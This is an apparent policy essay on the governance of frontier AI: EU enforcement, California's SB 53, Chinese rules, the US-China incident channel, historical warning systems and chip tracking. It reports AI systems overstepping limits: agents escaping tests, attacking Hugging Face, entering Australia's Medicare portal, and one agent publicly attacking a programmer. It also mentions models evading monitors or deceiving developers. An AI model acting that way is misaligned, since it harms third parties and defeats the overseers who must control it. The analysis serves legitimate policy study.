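In November the Commission asked more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. As of 6 December the Commission had opened neither and said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

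These investigations may fail on a point of law. Some lawyers argue that neither accident is covered by the Act because it exempts pre-market research and testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the accidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Article 55 gives that view some support because it requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate a model that a European customer uses to write emails, but not a test in which a more dangerous model escapes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the exemption's reach as an open question, and probably only a court can settle it.

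Even a successful case may take a long time. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes an implementing regulation that gives companies similar procedural rights in AI cases, including access to the file and the right to reply in writing to preliminary findings. These rights protect companies against arbitrary penalties, but several generations of frontier models can appear in two years. Restricting a model might be faster. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission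 would not say which model versions were available in the EU at the time.

The AI Office also has few staff for this work. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that it was adding 38 staff when enforcement began. Christoph cites a study recommending at least 160 for general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

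The American government may also resist. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. After the fine on X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States. The Commission could still fine OpenAI, but it would have to weigh the cost to European exporters.

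### The American rules

California's SB 53 is the main binding frontier AI law in the United States. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and regularly submit summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The EU Act may not cover such internal use. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the 3% of turnover that a large company could be fined under the EU Act.

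The law defines developers without regard to nationality, but California's ability to enforce it depends largely on where they are based. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so when the state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, it could be sure the company would appear in court. If agents from a laboratory in Hangzhou had attacked Hugging Face, California might have persuaded a court to hear the case and won by default, but it would have had trouble collecting any money or making the laboratory change its tests.

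Congress has three major proposals before it, and had enacted none of them as of 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In September OpenAI backed the bipartisan bill, which would require developers to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.
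- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

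A power to block models could keep a Chinese company from selling a dangerous model to American customers. Placing government evaluators inside Chinese laboratories would be much harder, because China would have to let them in. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress sits in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers in November partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. That result may help the sponsors.

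For now, the federal government relies on the "morally binding" White House accord of 29 September, a single page that states no penalties (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Wheeler objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. The government would then at least learn when a company had broken its word. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answers that existing laws already punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

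The accord would also give American negotiators little leverage in talks with Beijing. They could cite it as evidence of restraint, but they couldn't promise that the six companies would keep to it.

### China's rules at home and its new export controls

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, binding since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the provider is Chinese or foreign. Providers must file their algorithms and assess security only if their services could influence public opinion. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it. Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated content.

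China has more practical control over its market than the EU has over its own, because it already filters foreign websites. But the 2023 measures exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train and test a powerful model internally without being subject to them, although other laws would still apply. The European research exemption leaves a similar gap. Both gaps cover the stage at which the summer's accidents in the United States happened.

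In October 2026 China proposed controls on AI technology leaving the country. The draft list covers 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

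The draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

These controls mainly govern who gets Chinese technology, so they wouldn't by themselves keep a model under human control. But a licence requirement would let Beijing examine a restricted model before its developer published the weights, when refusing permission would still have an effect. No foreign government has this power over Alibaba or DeepSeek. The ministry might not use it for safety, though, since simplified licensing suggests that officials want most open releases to go ahead.

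### A company that stays, a company that leaves and a model already downloaded

OpenAI's 2023 dispute with Italy is an example of how a country can influence a foreign company that wants access to its market. In March, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. Italy got these changes without seizing anything or going to an American court.

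But a regulator could check most of those changes by opening the website. Market pressure would enforce a safety duty less well, because the Commission can't see from Brussels whether OpenAI has fixed its test environments. A company that wants to keep its European customers has a reason to answer questions, but also to make the answers look good.

DeepSeek responded differently in January 2025. When the Garante asked what personal data its chatbot collected, the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italy had protected some residents but learned little about the company, and it had less to threaten the company with in any future dispute.

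A company can also stay out of the EU market from the beginning. The law firm Freshfields says that, under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes use in the EU and another company builds its model into a product there anyway, the second company becomes the model's provider. This gives the EU a company to hold responsible, but a small European software company can hardly perform the risk assessments for a frontier model it didn't train.

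Excluding a developer from the market has a more basic weakness as a protection against loss of control. A state can keep an unsafe car off its roads by banning it, but an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory can attack a hospital in a country where its developer has never had a customer. The victims of the Hugging Face attack could be exposed to it without buying anything from OpenAI. Excluding a careless developer may even reduce the state's influence over the tests that could harm it.

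The Italian order had no effect on copies of DeepSeek's models. The company had published the weights of its R1 model that same month, and anyone could still download them. China's content rules bound DeepSeek's own service, but within about a month, in February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Someone could use similar methods to remove safety training.

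Once people have downloaded a model, no legal measure against its original developer works well. The developer can't recall the copies even if a court orders it to, and a fine would only punish it for the release. The EU Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties but not those with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes one of these still has to assess the danger. Nearly all the value of that duty comes before publication.

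A state can still act against people who run copies of a model on its territory. It can order a hosting site to remove the files, require local cloud companies to refuse certain uses, and prosecute anyone who uses the model to commit a crime. These steps make dangerous use less convenient, but they don't stop someone who has the hardware and a saved copy. The Commission's guidelines also leave a gap for modified models. A company that retrains a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that.

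Few governments seem ready for this. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reviewed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI. The review relied on public information and grouped those subjects together, so it can't show how many countries could deal with a dangerous open model.

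### Whether strict rules drive developers away

Critics argue that strict rules mostly move AI development to countries with weaker ones. Testing and paperwork cost money and delay releases. A developer can avoid them by building elsewhere or keeping its products out of the strict country, and other governments may loosen their own rules to attract it. The strict country then has less influence over the technology but faces at least as much danger. When the countries are rivals, critics also fear that the developer with fewer duties will build the most powerful system first.

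In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that EU rules spread abroad because the EU is a large market with capable regulators and a preference for strict standards. The rules must also protect people who can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate product for Europe. When all these conditions hold, companies adopt the European standard everywhere, even if no other government asks them to.

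Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. A developer is unlikely to pay for a second training run just for Europeans, so a rule about how it trains or secures a model would probably affect the version that everyone uses. But the developer can easily add a label, block a feature or delay a release in one region. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for duties that apply inside the laboratory, but the research exemption makes the Act's reach there uncertain.

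There is decent evidence that the European market moves companies towards compliance. Google and Meta said in July that they would adopt and develop transparency and watermarking tools, and OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Meta has refused to sign the Code of Practice but promised to work with the AI Office on compliance. These changes are real but among the cheaper ones. Nobody has yet shown that the Act made a foreign developer hold back a dangerous model or spend much more on controlling it.

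The evidence that rules drive companies away mostly concerns companies withholding products rather than relocating. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold from Europe its models that handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, doesn't let companies based in the EU use them directly. But Meta didn't move any laboratories, and its complaints concerned privacy law at least as much as the AI Act.

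There is less evidence that developers have moved their research. Most of the leading American laboratories were never in the EU, so the Act could hardly have driven them out. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That law is fairly light, so we can't infer from their staying what they would do if California required them to pause a training run.

The critics have a better case about governments, which can weaken strict rules to help businesses compete even if no company leaves. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they took effect. It linked the delay to missing technical standards, but it also presented the wider package as relief for businesses worried about competing.

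Market access gives the United States and China little leverage over each other's AI developers. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, so Beijing can't get much from either by threatening to exclude it. Chinese developers have more to lose in the United States, but many Americans use their open-weight models, which would remain available after a ban on the companies' services.

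The EU is better placed than the United States or China to apply the same law to companies from both countries, because those companies want European customers. McNeil names OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies that the AI Office will monitor. The EU could ask both how they test their models and fine either one for a false answer, as long as the company has something to lose in Europe. But it has no such power over a model that a company never sells in Europe, or one that an American or Chinese defence ministry keeps for itself.

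## The 2026 talks and warning systems between the United States and China

Because the United States and China have so little leverage over each other's developers, they have to deal with each other directly, and they began to do so in 2026. By late September they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI incident, but neither promised to restrain its developers.

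### From Beijing in May to New York in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but accounts of the result differ. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI safety and announced few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. American and Chinese officials had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but no second round followed.

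The 2026 talks began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Afterwards Bessent announced an American proposal for a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Chinese state media said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

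The trade setting was convenient because Bessent and He already had a working relationship. It also means that a dispute unrelated to AI could damage that relationship and disrupt the dialogue. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks might well collapse too.

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI should develop "always under human control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The White House published a fact sheet late on the 25th, and China issued its own statement the next day.

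Bessent described the American plans more fully on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the governments were setting up a direct way for either to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. He also expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary lists neither topic, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

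### "Super intelligence" in one text and AI in the other

The American and Chinese texts are both very short and mostly match. According to the White House fact sheet, the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and agreed on a channel for "SI incidents". The fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports a dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits, a next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents".

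The obvious difference between the fact sheet and the Chinese statement is the name they use for the technology. According to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. Beijing's foreign ministry said on 26 September that it "respects" and "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, which stops short of adopting it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Two days later, its spokesperson still referred to a "dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

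The new term could be just branding, since Trump uses it for AI in general. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and most would not apply it to a mid-sized coding agent. If such an agent escaped and shut down a port, a government that wanted to keep quiet could argue that the incident didn't involve "SI".

The American descriptions of the channel also differ. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. The fact sheet refers to "SI incidents" with no qualifier, and in November Bessent spoke of a serious incident involving a government's own models. It is unclear how the November description applies to open-weight models. If a criminal gang in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not regard the model as its own, or even know it had been used.

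### Whether the November exchange took place

There is no clear public evidence that the round of dialogue planned for November took place. On 11 November Sputnik's Chinese service reported Bessent as saying that Washington had begun work on a new round, under the headline that the two countries had launched one. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the exchange as due, with no date. On 24 November the Chinese media group Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article on what the two sides should discuss next, with a caption that still described the next round as "set for November". Neither government appears to have announced a meeting, a delegation or a result.

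The two leaders met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day, Bessent went further, claiming on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording was inconsistent, since he applied the rule to "any military decisions" at one point and only to the launch of a major military operation at another. A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's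 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should communicate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders.

The Shenzhen meeting produced a principle, and possibly a military one, but no public rules for the channel. The next chance to agree on them is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

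### What the public texts leave out

In September the two governments agreed that there would be a dialogue and that there would be a channel. The public texts don't settle any of the following:

- which incidents count, or who decides
- who staffs the line, and whether anyone is there at three in the morning
- how soon a government has to give notice
- whether the government that receives a notice has to answer it
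- whether anyone may inspect a laboratory to check what a notice says
- what follows if a government says nothing

Some of this may exist in private, since governments often keep the working details of crisis lines secret. But the first item can't easily work in secret, because companies have to know which incidents to report to their governments. Sun Bingyan, a Chinese scholar of international relations, said on the day the visit ended that the two sides still had to work out which AI risks call for prompt exchange, according to ifeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026).

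Neither text creates a duty. "Established a channel" means that a government may send a warning, but no public document requires it to.

### From detection to joint response

A working warning system has to get through six steps:

1. A developer or a victim detects that an AI system has done something dangerous.
2. The developer's government learns of it and assesses what happened and how far it could spread.
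3. Officials compare the incident with an agreed threshold.
4. If it crosses the threshold, they send notice to the other government.
5. The other government acknowledges the notice, so the sender knows that a responsible person has read it.
6. Both respond, for instance by blocking the system's network addresses, cancelling stolen passwords and telling their armed forces that this is not an attack.

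At least in the United States, the second step looks more likely to fail than the fourth, the phone call, which gets most of the public discussion. No federal AI law requires a developer to tell the federal government that it has lost control of a model, and California's incident reports go to the governor's emergency office. The Chinese government may be better placed, because rules in force since November 2025 give network operators no more than four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but it is unclear whether a laboratory would treat an escaped test agent as one. Bessent can pass on a warning only if someone has given it to him, and Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a key gap in the American proposal.

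Acknowledging a warning changes what its sender can safely do. Suppose an American AI agent escapes during a test and starts breaking into a Chinese power company. To Beijing, this looks like an American cyberattack. If Washington sends a warning and gets no reply, it doesn't know whether Chinese commanders have read it or are preparing to retaliate. Christopher LaRoche, a writer cited by EconoTimes, worries about this kind of misreading because the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

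A notice also has to be believable, since an attacker could claim an accident just as an honest government would. The warning is more credible if it includes information that helps the other side or that the sender would rather keep secret, such as the addresses the agent is using or the method for shutting it out. A government planning an attack would be unlikely to reveal those.

### Which incidents should cross the threshold

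*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public proposal for a threshold. The paper compares AI rules as of April 2026 with reporting systems in health, finance and aviation. It sets out eight questions, asked in sequence, that sort each incident into one of three categories: "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should hear about it, and "discard" if neither applies.

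Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause, which they can answer with different levels of confidence, and whether the incident falls under an exclusion such as military use. They then check for three events that trigger immediate escalation, even if no one has been hurt: a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control. For any other incident, they ask whether it shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case they judge the group together, and they rate the severity of the harm on a five-level scale. Finally, they ask whether the incident is spreading across borders, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere.

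Gomez and colleagues tried the sequence on ten incidents, most of them real and well documented. They rated five "escalate", including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. Two were rated "alert": an exposed database with about 1.5 million login tokens, and an AI agent that researched and publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. The other three were rated "discard", including the reported use of AI to choose military targets, because existing rules exclude military systems. Ten cases are too few to show that the method is reliable, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently, as Gomez and colleagues accept.

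Gomez and colleagues' criticism of existing law seems stronger than the test itself. Most current rules apply only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, and the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for nearly all its serious incidents. But a developer that discovers a theft usually can't see what the thief does next, so it doesn't know about any resulting harm, and the eventual victims don't know what caused it. Gomez and colleagues find that only one trigger in the two laws works without confirmed harm, SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

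For two rivals, the short list of automatic triggers is probably the most useful part. Hostile governments would argue over a five-level severity scale, but whether someone has stolen the weights is much closer to a yes-or-no question. "Loss of control" would be that clear only if the parties defined it, for example as any AI system that operates outside the developer's network without permission for more than an hour.

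The military exclusion would be a serious problem because it would leave out the incidents where a warning could matter most. If a defence ministry's agent escapes, the other side has more reason to fear an attack than if the agent belongs to a software company.

### The Medicare breach, step by step

In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, a model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

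Australia is a close American ally, and a US-China channel wouldn't have covered it. But suppose the portal had been Chinese and the channel had been running.

The warning might well never have reached Washington. The incident caused no reported injury or major damage, so on its face it falls outside SB 53's rule on loss of control, and no federal law would have required OpenAI to report it. If OpenAI had told the government anyway, officials would have had to decide whether the incident crossed the threshold for a warning. Under the wording Bessent used in September, it would have to affect national security, and an official could reasonably decide that an incident involving a health statistics website did not. Under the scheme of Gomez and colleagues, it would probably count, either as a loss of developer control, which triggers immediate escalation, or as a near miss, which triggers an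 alert.

The delay was at least two months, even on the most generous reading of the dates, from the end of June to the beginning of September. Acknowledgement and joint response could start only after that. The damage seems to have been small in this case, but a warning that came two months late would be useless against an agent that copies itself or keeps attacking. Such a delay would also leave the portal's operators unaware of a security hole that someone else could use.

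A hotline between Washington and Beijing would have shortened the delay only if the company had first been required to report. The lack of a reporting requirement is easier to fix than distrust between the two governments, because each government can fix it alone.

### Three older warning systems

Governments have built warning systems with rivals before, and they have differed in how much they asked of their members.

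| System | What calls for notice | Deadline | Duty to answer | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | Whatever either leader chooses to send | None | None, but each side must deliver messages promptly to its leader | None |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith" | Prompt answers to affected states, as far as reasonably practicable | None, though states may be able to take a dispute to court |
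| International Health Regulations, 2005 version | A few listed diseases always; other events that meet two of four tests | 24 hours after the national assessment | First reply within 24 hours when the World Health Organization (WHO) asks | None |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. It was a teleprinter link, and operators tested it every hour, so each side would soon notice if the other stopped listening. The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate.

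The 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union did not require either side to notify the other of anything. The first rule about using the line came eight years later, in a separate 1971 agreement that required each side to notify the other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter regarded as false.

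Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing can refuse calls as a way of showing anger, which could be dangerous in an emergency that lasts minutes.

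The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow said nothing publicly until the evening of the 28th, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Governments adopted the nuclear convention five months after this failure to give notice. The convention's weak point turned out to be its threshold, because the duty to notify covers only releases that matter for other states' safety. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear site. Russia denied that there had been an accident there, and no country has ever given notice of one. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that the duty never applied.

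The health rules are the most demanding, and they were also a response to late reporting. China had its first SARS cases in November 2002 but didn't report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. The rules of the time didn't cover new diseases, so governments rewrote them. Gomez and colleagues take their idea of automatic triggers from the new version, which requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS.

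Even these rules depend on governments to report their own bad news. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's staff in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked Beijing about it on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, past the 24-hour limit. Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genome by early January, but no one published it until 11 January. In 2019, Tanzania failed to give the WHO details of suspected Ebola cases despite repeated requests. Neither country received a formal penalty.

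Deadlines helped in one respect, because the WHO could say that a reply was overdue, which nobody could say about the hotline. But in the worst cases the first warning came from Swedish detectors or from someone reading a website, not from the government concerned. AI incidents may offer fewer such clues. An agent that attacks foreign computers leaves traces on them, but a theft of weights, or a model that evades its monitors inside a closed data centre, may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

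### Why a government might stay silent

Reporting an AI incident to a rival reveals what a state's AI systems can do. If a Chinese laboratory reported that an experimental agent had escaped three layers of isolation, American intelligence would learn of this capability and might guess how advanced the next model was. Some officials would want to classify the incident before anyone considered warning Washington, because the capability has obvious military uses.

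An incident report also shows a rival where the reporting state is weak. A report of stolen weights reveals that a laboratory's security failed, and a report that an agent got into the electricity grid suggests that other attackers could follow. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, as arguing for dialogue partly because it helps the United States understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That argument may win support for the talks in Washington, but it gives any Chinese official who reads it a reason to say less. American officials likewise have a reason to withhold information that China could exploit.

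Honest reporting can bring punishment too. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within two days several governments had banned travellers from the region. A Chinese official deciding whether to report an escaped model would know that Bessent already calls Chinese models "dangerous" and that Washington tightened its chip restrictions again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington could easily use the report to justify further restrictions. An American official would worry more about lawsuits, bad press and a president strongly committed to leaving the industry alone.

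The company may hide the incident from its own government for much the same reasons. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are the first to see most AI hazards and have the least incentive to report them.

Some measures could make states more willing to report AI incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information and even begin with incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A notice could give the time of an incident, the systems at risk and the means of blocking the agent, but leave out how the model caused the incident. International aviation rules require states to investigate accidents and serious near misses without assigning blame, so that people have less to lose by talking. Similarly, two rivals could promise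 not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions, but the promise would be hard to believe because a government can always find other grounds.

None of this helps with the most valuable secrets. If an accident shows that a laboratory has built a model far ahead of its rival's best, concealing the accident may bring more advantage than any goodwill from a warning.

### A first step or a substitute for restraint

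Supporters of the channel make the fairly modest case that governments should build what they can now. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism only requires the two sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hopes for something between cooperation and unbridled competition. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doesn't think AI is ready for arms control, partly because negotiators lack the data. Abiri calls the agreement a good first step and says the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since a channel for incidents operates only after something has gone wrong.

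The opposing worry is that no further step will follow. A channel requires very little, makes good publicity and lets both leaders say they are dealing with the danger while their companies keep racing. There is some evidence for this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the agreement by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that little would change in the competition itself. The heads of two of the leading laboratories had asked for more. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways to verify them and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing took up only the idea of an alert system.

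The hotline Bessent proposed could have replaced limits on American AI developers only if such limits were otherwise possible, and in September 2026 they don't seem to have been. Trump had publicly opposed slowing down, arguing that China would catch up, and he probably wouldn't have accepted limits even if Bessent hadn't proposed a hotline.

The Cold War record doesn't settle whether a hotline leads to limits on weapons. Six weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. But the Soviet stockpile then grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to roughly 40,000 by 1986. The hotline probably made an accidental war less likely throughout this period, but it didn't limit the weapons and wasn't designed to.

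There is therefore a good case for the channel as a safeguard against misunderstanding, but a weaker one for it as a step towards enforceable duties, because so far it contains no duty to enforce. Adding one wouldn't take much trust. The governments could agree on two or three events that always require notice, a deadline in hours for giving it, a reply within a day and a test message every morning. Each could also require its own developers to report those events to it. These rules would make a late or missing notice a recognisable breach, but they wouldn't help either side discover an incident that the other had decided to hide.

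## Finding the chips and data centres covered by an agreement

A government can hide an AI accident more easily than it can hide the machines involved. Most proposals for verifying compliance with an AI agreement therefore call for finding the chips and data centres first, then checking what developers do with them.

### Why most proposals count chips

Chips are easier to track than software or ideas. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, and researchers who change employers take what they know with them, but a chip is a physical object, and making an advanced one takes an extremely complicated factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024) report in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 facilities in the world fabricate leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point to other bottlenecks. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that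 these chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The chips also use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat that a data centre has to remove.

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips more than data centres. When they wrote, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI, and some data centres ran governments' classified networks. Opening every large data centre to inspectors would be very intrusive and mostly turn up nothing relevant.

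Inspectors could prevent secret AI projects by accounting for nearly every AI chip and showing that each is doing something permitted, but only if dangerous development needs a lot of compute. If they accounted for 99% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, about 200,000 would still be missing. That is too few for a dangerous training run that takes a million chips, but far more than enough for one that takes a thousand.

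### Whether dangerous AI will keep needing many chips

Frontier training runs use very large numbers of chips today, but the number needed for any given capability keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed by about a factor of three each year. If a model took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022, an equally capable one would have taken about 1,000 two years later. The estimate dates from 2024, and AI systems have since taken over a good deal of AI research, so the current rate may be higher.

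Better algorithms help all developers, so those with the most chips will probably keep building the most capable models. If governments only wanted to monitor the leading developers, they could keep watching the largest sites. That wouldn't be enough if they feared a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, because a model with that ability is dangerous even when more capable models exist. A finished model may also become dangerous through further training or heavy use, which can take far less compute than the original training run. Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of the main training run is a very imperfect proxy for danger.

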